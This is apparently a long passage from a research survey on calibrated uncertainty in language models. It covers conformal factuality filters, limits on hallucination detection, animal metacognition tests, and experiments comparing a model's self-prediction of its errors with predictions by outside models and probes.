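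$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The guarantee holds even if the model is neither calibrated nor accurate, but a poor score makes the sets larger. If the scores were random, each option would stay in the set with a probability of about 90%, so the set for a four-option question would contain 3.6 options on average, which would make it useless.

The 90% coverage is an average over questions like those in the calibration set. If half the questions are about geography and half are about history, 99% coverage on one and 81% on the other satisfies the guarantee. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't prevent individual confident errors. If the model gives Saskatoon 97% and the correct answer, Regina, 1%, the prediction set contains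 only Saskatoon, and the miss counts towards the permitted 10%.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Open-ended text has no list of options to choose from, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, filter claims instead. Their system splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below a cutoff. For each graded calibration answer, it finds the lowest cutoff that would remove every false claim. With 99 graded answers and a 10% error target, it applies the 90th smallest of these cutoffs to all new answers. The probability that all the remaining claims in a new answer are true is then at least 90%, counting an answer with no claims left as true.

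Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. Their best scoring method counted how often a claim recurred in five further samples. On biographies, filtering by this score raised the share of wholly true answers from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. A paragraph on Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, for instance, shrank to his dates and the fact that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia. The guarantee came from outside the model, but the number of claims removed to meet it depended on a signal from the model, the consistency of its outputs.

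*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how large that drawback can be. It applies claim deletion to systems that search several times before answering, and tests two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 60 questions from each of three datasets.

| | No filter | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claim | 56–76% | 89–91% | 96–97% |
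| Claims kept | 100% | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with anything left | 100% | 32–78% | 10–51% |

Both targets look well met partly because empty answers count as successes. At the 95% target for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, only 9.7% of answers had any text left, and 71.7% of those were fully supported. This is partly due to the small sample. Each run had 30 calibration answers, so at this target the formula for *k* picks the 30th smallest cutoff, which is the strictest. One calibration answer that needed an unusually strict cutoff could therefore determine how much the system deleted from every answer. The labels were also weaker than Mohri and Hashimoto's, because the model that wrote the answers also judged whether the evidence supported them.

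The averaging problem also occurs in practice. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) aimed for 80% of filtered answers to be free of false claims, across eight kinds of subject. Gemma-3 12B met this target overall, but the rate was 88% for movies and only 65% for artworks. The team then trained a small network to predict from the prompt how strict the cutoff should be. This brought every category to between 78% and 81%, although the system was not given the prompt's category. The filter still removed about four-fifths of the true claims, since stricter filtering of artworks offset looser filtering of movies.

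Deletion also works badly for some texts. If a filter removes one step of a mathematical solution, later steps may lose their support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) sample 20 complete answers to a prompt, discard those whose combined claim scores fall below a calibrated cutoff, and pick from the rest, with abstention always available. On competition mathematics, this method met the same targets as deletion and gave complete solutions more often when the targets were strict. On biographies, a language model acting as judge preferred the method's actual answers but rated refusals so low that deletion came out ahead overall. If none of a model's likely answers is good, the method can only abstain.

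All these guarantees no longer hold when new cases don't resemble the calibration set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to text from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. Adding similar falsehoods to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

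Keeping more text at the same guarantee requires a better score, which need not come from a large model. Chen and colleagues tested a checker with 184 million parameters that judges whether a reference text supports a claim. On biographies, it matched or beat the confidence ratings of much larger language models. It needed about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b by the paper's estimates, although the abstract gives a reduction of more than a hundredfold. The checker had no access to the generating model's state, but it was given the right Wikipedia page, which a deployed system would first have to find.

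### What labelled errors make possible

Every method so far depends on someone labeling errors. A theorem suggests that detectors generally can't work without such labels. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. A detector isn't told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time and can test whether a language model would generate any given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct verdict about whether the model ever generates a falsehood.

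Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could also work out which world it is in. Learning theorists have studied that problem since the 1960s, and it is unsolvable for most collections of worlds. For example, suppose a model generates statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first *n* are, for some unknown *n*. A detector that has been shown the true statements 1 to 50 can't tell whether statement 51 is false or just hasn't come up yet. Either answer could be wrong, and an adversary who chooses the order of the true statements can make the detector keep changing its answer forever.

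If the detector also receives false statements labeled as false, it can flag the model as soon as the model turns out to generate one of them. Every falsehood eventually appears on the list, so the detector will eventually flag a model that generates any falsehood and will never flag one that generates none. This works for every countable collection of worlds.

That proof relies almost entirely on the labels, and its conditions are generous. Every statement eventually gets a correct label, the detector has unlimited time, and its verdict concerns the model as a whole rather than any single answer. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. The theorem also doesn't favor external layers over metacognition, because both need examples of error. A model that had learned only from true text would face the same obstacle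 in judging its own output.

### Putting tacit knowledge on record

Facts are easiest to check when someone has written them down. Much of the knowledge that makes a model useful, such as which design suits which program, has no written source to check it against. *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods fall short here. Retrieval, for example, can confirm what a source says but can't check how the model reasons from it.

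One proposal is for people and AI systems to record knowledge as "Knowledge Objects". Each would contain a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and limits, and a record of who has validated it. In the proposal's example, an AI coding assistant has learned that sharing a single database-connection object causes errors in busy web services. It records this rule and cites 12 incident reports. A senior engineer endorses the rule for web services. Six weeks later, a colleague finds a case where it fails and adds the exception. The next user sees the rule together with its evidence, endorsement and exception.

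Liu, Li and colleagues argue that human checking can keep up with machine output because not everything needs the same scrutiny, and one engineer's check can serve the next 99 people who ask. That works for recurring questions, but less well for unusual ones, where a model is also more likely to be guessing. They also argue that people will still be needed if AI systems learn to verify themselves, because a model can't catch errors it makes consistently, and a person has to take responsibility in high-stakes work anyway. Responsibility is a separate issue from accuracy, and is a good reason to keep people involved even if verification becomes excellent.

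Liu, Li and colleagues also answer critics who think that wikis, or future retrieval and memory systems, will do the same job. They say that wikis hold what people chose to document, and that validation would be optional in systems designed for retrieval. This is a claim about how organizations behave, and a wiki with a compulsory validation field would come close to the proposal. They answer the worry that forms will put users off by saying that the software would fill in the structure in the background.

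The paper reports no experiment. Its proposed next step is to test whether validated objects reduce errors compared with unvalidated context. That test would also have to address two gaps in the proposal. First, the rule the system writes down may not be the one that drives the model's answers, since, as the paper notes, models' explanations often don't match how they reach their decisions. Second, a validated rule still has to fit the case at hand. When Bob asks about his own database, something must judge whether Alice's endorsement covers it, and that judgment is again tacit.

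## How to tell self-monitoring from reading outside cues

A model that hedges when it is likely to be wrong may be detecting its own uncertainty, or it may have learned which kinds of question are hard. The two are hard to distinguish by behavior alone, and psychologists who study animals have argued about the same problem since 1995.

### The opt-out test

That year, J. D. Smith and colleagues published the first report of metacognition in a nonhuman animal. They trained a dolphin to press one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 Hz and another when the tone was lower. The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 Hz. The team then added a third paddle, which let the dolphin skip a trial and get an easy one instead. The dolphin rarely skipped tones well below 2,100 Hz, but skipped more often as they got closer to it.

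The dolphin may have felt unsure, but Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, gives three other explanations. It may have learned by association that tones just below 2,100 Hz seldom earned a reward. It may have learned to skip whenever it hesitated, which it did on hard trials. Or it may have chosen the third paddle because neither of the others attracted it much. Hampton suggests testing the first explanation by moving the task to a new range, such as 3,100 Hz against lower tones. A dolphin that had learned to act on doubt would skip the hard trials immediately, while one that had learned about particular tones would have to learn which of the new ones to skip.

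Hampton distinguishes private mechanisms, which use a subject's privileged access to its own mental states, from public ones, which use information that others can observe. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you search your memory. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you consider your training and the child's age, so your friend could predict your success about as well as you could.

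In a 2001 experiment, Hampton tried to exclude the public cues. Monkeys saw an image, waited, and then chose between a memory test that earned a preferred reward if they passed and a guaranteed reward that they liked less. They had to choose before the test appeared, so they couldn't react to how hard it looked. On other trials they had to take the test, and they were less accurate on these than on the tests they chose. When Hampton showed no image, they nearly always declined the test. An onlooker could also have noticed the missing image, so the accuracy gap is better evidence of self-monitoring. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports the same gap in a task about the order in which images had appeared.

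Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely remaining explanation, but others doubted that the evidence required it. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, describe a model that passes most of the animal tests using only familiar principles of learning. Crystal and Foote (2009), who had reported metacognition in rats in 2007, wrote that low-level mechanisms were enough to explain the data from existing methods. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, then withheld feedback until the end of each block of trials, so that monkeys couldn't link a reward to a particular stimulus. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied that simple reinforcement learning could explain this as well.

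Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) write in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that most researchers now agree simple association can't explain all the results in apes and macaques, although no single method excludes every alternative. Some of the most useful evidence comes from monkeys with an impaired prefrontal cortex, which could remember something yet behave as if they didn't. Subias and colleagues add that people use outside cues when judging their own knowledge, so a subject that uses such cues may still be monitoring itself.

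### Why hedging may be imitation

Unlike dolphins, language models learn from text in which people describe their own doubts. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) warns that a model can produce convincing introspective reports from its memory of such text. Ackerman therefore adapts the opt-out test into games that don't rely on self-reports.

A model that imitates human hedges would express the uncertainty of human writers, which can differ greatly from its own. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so the training text would teach a model to state birthdays flatly, even when it is guessing. Historians hedge about disputed dates, so a model might hedge about them too, even if it gave the same date on every attempt. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may also express little uncertainty because developers tune their style after the initial training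 to suit people, who tend to dislike expressions of uncertainty. Changing that tuning could make a model hedge more without making it any better at detecting its errors.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to have privileged access and also to represent something about its own representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could be reliable without this kind of self-monitoring. That matters for claims about introspection, but a similar alarm for wrong answers would be just as useful to someone who only wants trustworthy confidence. For calibrated uncertainty, it is enough to ask whether an internal signal adds information about errors and whether the system acts on it.

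### Separating insight from skill

Before asking where a model's confidence comes from, we need to measure how well it separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures this, but it also tends to rise as the model gets better at the task itself. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain why in *How to measure metacognition*, using the example of someone who guesses every answer on a two-choice test. This person is right only by luck, so they can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

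Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a judgment about noisy evidence. Type-1 performance is how well a subject tells two states of the world apart, and type-2 performance is how well its confidence tells its right answers from its wrong ones. Take a task from Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, in which a model must decide whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. Suppose the evidence of a deletion follows a bell curve for intact sentences and another, with the same spread but a higher average, for altered ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

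$$d' = z(h) - z(f),$$

where *h* is the share of altered sentences that the model flags, *f* is the share of intact sentences that it flags by mistake, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

An ideal judge of its own answers would use all of this evidence, and would be more confident the further the evidence lay from the cutoff between "deleted" and "intact". Its AUROC would therefore depend on *d′* and on where the cutoff lies. If the cutoff is midway between the two averages, so that the model is equally accurate on both kinds of sentence, that AUROC is

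$$\frac{\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}) - \Phi(d'/2)^2}{2\,\Phi(d'/2)\,\Phi(-d'/2)},$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Meta-*d′* reverses the calculation. It is the *d′* at which an ideal judge would produce the confidence ratings we actually observe. Dividing it by the real *d′* gives the share of the available evidence that reaches the confidence ratings.

| | Accuracy | *d′* | AUROC | Meta-*d′* | Meta-*d′* / *d′* |
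|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 69% | 1.0 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 84% | 2.0 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

In this invented example, model B has the higher AUROC, but only because it is better at the task. Model A's confidence is as good as its evidence allows, while model B loses 30% of its evidence when it rates its confidence. If B used all of its evidence, its AUROC would be 0.80.

Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 trials of each. Every ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* was above 0.5 and below the ideal of 1. GPT-5 was much better at the missing-word task, with more than twice the *d′* of either other model, but its ratio was not far enough above theirs to firmly conclude that it was better at judging its own answers.

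Meta-*d′* doesn't work for open-ended questions such as "When was Adam Kalai born?", because there is no choice between two states from which to compute *d′*. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, shows that forcing the measure onto such questions makes the ratio come out near 1 almost regardless of the model. Cacioli had done this in an earlier version of the paper, and now measures the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

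$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The two-level score from the opening section removes 0.12 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty, or about 13%. On trivia questions, token probabilities removed 15% to 30% for Cacioli's four open-weight models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Grading errors can distort these figures. Cacioli's first automated grader missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it didn't recognize answers inside longer sentences. After the grading was corrected, Mistral fell from first to third of the four.

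None of these measures can identify the source of a model's confidence. A model whose confidence depended only on question length could score well if long questions happened to be hard.

### Six tests

Telling self-monitoring from reading outside cues requires changing one thing at a time, as Hampton did when he left out the image. The table lists the results we should expect if models need to monitor themselves, and those we should expect if an external layer is enough.

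| Test | If models need self-monitoring | If an external layer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with an equally informed outsider | The model predicts its own errors better | The outsider predicts them equally well |
| Change what the model knows but keep the question fixed | The model's confidence follows the change, and outside estimates become outdated | New samples or graded answers soon update the outside estimate |
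| Alter an internal confidence signal | The model hedges and searches in the wrong places, and the system makes more errors | The external layer keeps errors about the same |
| Move to unfamiliar topics | The model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, while outside predictors get worse | Outside predictors hold up, or recover with a few new labels |
| Remove or corrupt a tool | The model relies on what it knows and questions bad results | Other outside checks catch the failure |
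| Compare methods at equal cost | Self-assessment beats any outside method that uses as much computation | Some outside method does as well |

For a fair comparison, the outsider needs the same question and answer, as well as a record of the model's past mistakes. The outsider's capability also matters. A much stronger model may detect errors because it knows the right answers. That would show that the weaker model can do without self-monitoring, but not that its internal states contain no additional information.

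*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider who has the weights could run the model again. A person who reads their temperature off a thermometer learns something about their own body, but anyone else in the room could have read it too. By this standard, a model would have a real advantage if it could report in a few words the same information a script gets from 20 more samples.

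Changing what the model knows is the closest equivalent of Hampton's trials without an image, and it is better in one respect, because an onlooker can't see the change. Later experiments do this by damaging the model's knowledge. Altering the internal signal shows whether the model acts on it, but not whether the signal is useful. A model might consistently follow a useless signal, and a large enough alteration might disrupt its answers for unrelated reasons.

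### Why the final score is not enough

Suppose a model correctly answers 45 of 50 questions about famous people and none of 50 about obscure people, and searching gives it the right answer 90% of the time for either group. One agent built on this model always searches, another searches when its confidence is low, and a third searches when the name is obscure. All three get 90 answers right, but the first makes 100 searches and the others make 50. If the search engine starts returning falsehoods and the agents believe them, the first agent gets nothing right and the others still get 45. Neither result distinguishes the agent that uses its own confidence from the one that uses a public cue. Distinguishing them requires questions on which they would act differently, such as questions about obscure people that the model can answer.

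A two-by-two experiment could measure what self-monitoring adds to a whole system. The design and its numbers are this reference's own illustration. The same model answers the same questions under four conditions, with its internal confidence signal available or hidden, and an external layer, such as a second model with a search engine, present or absent. To hide the signal, the experimenters swap its values between questions on similar topics, so the values look normal but carry no information about the particular answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0. The interaction is the score with both the signal and the external layer, minus the two scores with only one of them, plus the score with neither.

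| Pattern | Neither | Internal signal only | External layer only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 20 | 40 | 40 | 42 | −18 |
| Complements | 20 | 25 | 30 | 55 | +20 |
| Internal signal idle | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| External layer idle | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

The most important comparison for the dispute is between "external layer only" and "both". If their scores are nearly equal, the system doesn't need the internal signal, even if that signal is useful by itself. Finding that the two signals are substitutes therefore supports the external view, and a developer could choose the cheaper one. If they are complements, the result supports the view that models need metacognition, though it also shows that metacognition works best with outside help.

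Each pattern can also arise for less interesting reasons. If the external layer already catches almost every error, the internal signal can add little, and the two will look like substitutes. An informative internal signal will look useless if the system ignores it, so the experimenters should also measure how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The external layer can't be a script that resamples the model, because resampling also measures the model's own uncertainty, and the two would almost inevitably look like substitutes.

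The choice of questions could also decide the result. When the model is guessing a birthday, its own uncertainty and a search engine could each prevent the same errors, so they would probably look like substitutes. When the model is confidently wrong, as with Saskatoon, its uncertainty would give no warning and only the external layer could help. An average over both kinds of question would depend mainly on how many of each the experimenters included, so they should report the results for each kind separately.

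## Experiments comparing a model's self-prediction with an outsider's

A model must have some ability to predict its own errors before it can predict them better than an outsider. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested for this ability in two ways and showed that Anthropic's models of the time, which had up to 52 billion parameters, had it to some degree.

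In one test, a model answered a question, then was shown the question with its answer and chose between "True" and "False". The probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence. When the prompt included some worked examples, answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On short-answer tasks, the ratings improved when the model first saw five of its own attempts at the question. But the test measures how well a model judges an answer, whoever wrote it. The models had no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's, and models of every size judged answers written by smaller models more accurately.

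The other test measured whether a model could predict, before answering, that it would get a question right. The team sampled 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions, graded them, and trained the model to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. On new trivia questions, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. The same predictor had some success on other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 in arithmetic, 0.69 in writing Python functions and 0.62 in mathematical word problems, though its calibration on these tasks was often poor. Its predictions could also rise when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model's estimated chance of knowing the answer rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

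This could be self-knowledge, but as Kadavath and colleagues pointed out, the model could instead have learned how hard questions are in general. Self-knowledge seems plausible because different models know different things, and a pattern learned from trivia shouldn't reveal which sums a model will get wrong. General difficulty could also explain the result, because long sums are hard for most models and a relevant article makes a question easier for most of them.

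To separate the two explanations, they compared two models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. On the trivia test, only A got 650 of the questions right, and only B got another 826 right. A's average estimate of its own chances was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. The estimates therefore reflected what each particular model knew, but only slightly. They also trained each model to predict the other's results. B predicted its own results better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85, but the two were equally good at predicting A's.

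### What the question gives away

A predictor can do well by learning which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well this works on its own. They used sBERT, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. With 22.7 million parameters, it is too small to store many facts. They trained one classifier on sBERT's output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer each question correctly, and a similar one on LLaMA's own hidden states, the activations it produces as it processes the question.

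| Questions | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC from LLaMA's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, tested on new subject areas | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, tested on new subject areas and without two-option questions | 0.62 | 0.73 |

On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, an outsider given only LLaMA's past results predicted whether it would answer correctly almost as well as the probe of LLaMA's own states. LLaMA got nearly everything right in some subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others, so the outsider could often predict the result from the subject alone. Other datasets contain different clues. One is the number of options, since a model guessing between two will be right about half the time. Some answer keys are also incomplete, so a model that names a field other than physics for Daniel Bernoulli may be marked wrong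 even if it is right, and a classifier can learn where such gaps occur.

When the test questions came from new subject areas, both predictors got worse, but the probe's lead on ParaRel grew from 0.06 to 0.13. The hidden states therefore contain something useful that sBERT's output lacks. A simpler score held up better. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and computed the score from the probabilities it gave to the most likely first tokens. The score's AUROC was 0.69 on the original ParaRel questions and 0.73 on the new subject areas. It may have held up because it carries so little information about the subject.

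Seo and colleagues' measure of genuine self-awareness, the probe's lead over sBERT, is probably too high, because a larger outside model would detect things about a question that sBERT misses, such as how obscure a person is. They argue more convincingly that a model can pass SelfAware, a dataset that tests whether models recognize unanswerable questions, through reading comprehension. For example, the dataset labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable no matter who is answering or what they know.

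Cues outside the model also explain some results that seemed to show models reading their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama models sentences with labels computed from the models' own hidden states, then had them predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers using only the representations of the input words matched or beat the models on one version of the task. In another version, the labels largely matched whether a sentence described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues removed that correlation, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

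### A second model as the outsider

A language model of similar size is a fairer outsider to compare against than sBERT. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Given only the question, Llama predicted correctly 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%. The two models were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's results.

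Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little privileged knowledge of their own correctness, but these two percentages are weak evidence for that. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting that Llama will be right would score about as well as either model. The tie could mean that Llama has no special access to its own errors, or that accuracy is too insensitive to detect such access. A ranking measure such as AUROC would be more informative.

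When the predictors could also see Llama's answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen, which gets 83.5% of MMLU right, knowing more of the correct answers. The result therefore doesn't rule out that Llama has privileged knowledge about itself.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, to estimate whether an answer was right, given the question and the answer. They trained this general predictor on graded answers from eight models, with close to 10,000 examples from each.

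| Model whose answers are in question | Its own untrained judgment (AUROC) | Qwen3-8B trained on that model's record | Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.707 | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

An outsider judged Phi-3-mini's new answers far better than Phi-3-mini itself did, even though none of the eight records came from that model. In a version of the experiment where the predictor saw only the question and the chosen option, hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor learned therefore seems to apply to models in general. It could draw on its own knowledge of the subject, on which questions models tend to get wrong, and on how they phrase doubtful answers.

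However, the table compares a trained outsider with untrained insiders. The outsider was trained on outside information, since a judge with access to the correct answers graded every example in the records, and the models rating themselves had no such training. Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its own record. It then reached an AUROC of 0.835 on its own answers, compared with 0.867 for the general predictor. But the general predictor is also a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, and the eight records it learned from include Qwen3-8B's. The comparison therefore shows that other models' mistakes are useful training data, not that an outsider beats a model with the same training.

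The general predictor ranked answers well on a new dataset, but its calibration got worse. After training on MMLU, it had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, which matched a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself. Its ECE was 0.105, against 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA examples lowered its ECE to 0.031.

A small external model can therefore provide a better confidence score than a large model's unaided confidence estimate. When at most 5% of the answers given could be wrong, coverage (the share of questions answered) was 30.0% higher with the general predictor than with Llama3-70B's own probabilities. A developer who has graded answers from several models would have little reason to use Llama's own confidence estimates instead. The experiment doesn't test whether Llama's internal states could improve the general predictor.

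### Questions on which models disagree

Models tend to get the same questions right, which makes privileged knowledge hard to detect. Suppose a target model and another model are both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions. If we predict that the target will be right exactly when the other model is, we score 80% overall but 0% on the 200 questions where they differ. An outsider that can estimate only its own chances of success can therefore predict the target's results well overall, even with no information about the target.

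Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, designed an experiment to address this problem, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's, recorded while reading the question. They trained the probes on all kinds of question, then tested them on the full sets and on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

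On the full sets of questions, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's probes had an AUROC about 0.02 higher than the best outsider's on factual questions, but Gemma's states were also usually the best at predicting the other models' results. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states predicted its results better than the outsider's did in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

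Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states close:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{outsider}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{outsider}}}$$

The gain is smaller in AUROC itself. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model added as a further outsider, the gain for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 and was statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations. We can work out the scores from the two published figures. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on trivia closed 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so that distance was about 0.50. The outsider therefore scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. By the same calculation, the models' own probes scored between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 across all nine combinations. Using the best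 layer instead of an average over layers raises the range to about 0.53 to 0.59. Even a probe with full access to the model's states did little better than guessing on these questions.

The test also favors the insider. It keeps only the questions on which the outsider's own result, right or wrong, is the opposite of the insider's, so part of the gap may come from the outsider being misled. This doesn't undermine the claim that privileged knowledge exists, because the outsider can be misled in this way only if its states hold information about its own chances of success that the question alone doesn't give. But the gap doesn't measure how much a model's states would add to an outside predictor in ordinary use.

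The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense, because whether a model remembers a date depends on what it happened to learn, while the difficulty of a calculation depends more on the problem. The advantage on factual questions also appeared only about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and then grew, as we might expect if it came from retrieving a memory. Familiar names seem to matter too. When Ashuach and colleagues gave the models only the names and nouns from each question, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets. The mathematics result is less certain for GSM1K, one of the two mathematics datasets, because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

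An advantage that appears only when two models disagree is of little use to someone who wants a confidence score for every question, because the outsider does about as well on the full set. It matters more to someone choosing between the two models' answers, because the choice makes a difference only when they disagree and one of them is right.

Even there, the measured signal is weak. Suppose each model is right on 100 of the 200 questions that divide them, so that choosing at random gives 100 right answers. If the target's own states have an AUROC of 0.57 on these questions and the scores follow bell curves, choosing the target whenever its score is high gives about 110, or ten more correct answers in 1,000. The three models in the experiment are of similar size and presumably learned from similar text. The benefit could be larger for a model trained on documents that other models have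 never seen, since its successes would be harder to predict from theirs.

### Predicting what a model will say

A model might be able to predict its own behavior even if it can't predict whether it will be right. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models about hypothetical replies. For example, a model might be given the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of the word it would write next, without writing out its reasoning. If that word would be "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The team trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behavior.

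On new kinds of task, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies. Its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, although it had received no examples of predicting the new behavior.

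This is much stronger evidence of privileged access than the experiments on correctness provide, and it bears directly on faithful uncertainty. Binder and colleagues trained the models only on their most likely replies, but the predictions also reflected how often the models gave other replies. On an animal-naming task, training Llama on its own behavior reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while the error fell only to 21.3 when another model made the predictions. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties. Still, a model that can report the spread of its answers without sampling them has part of what faithful hedging requires.

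Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would say and then reading off the requested property. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but point out that it needn't involve a second process that monitors the first. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* likewise attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, without any explicit awareness of its processing. For calibrated confidence, the amount of computation matters more than the mechanism. An outsider who can run the model can find its next word with about the same computation, and can also see how likely the alternatives were if the service reveals token probabilities. By Song and colleagues' proposed standard, the self-prediction is then no better than a third party's.

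The ability was also narrow. Trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. This fits the proposed explanation, since a long reply would be hard to simulate internally in one step. When the task was to predict whether Llama would abandon an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o 76.5%. The training brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, reports that when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

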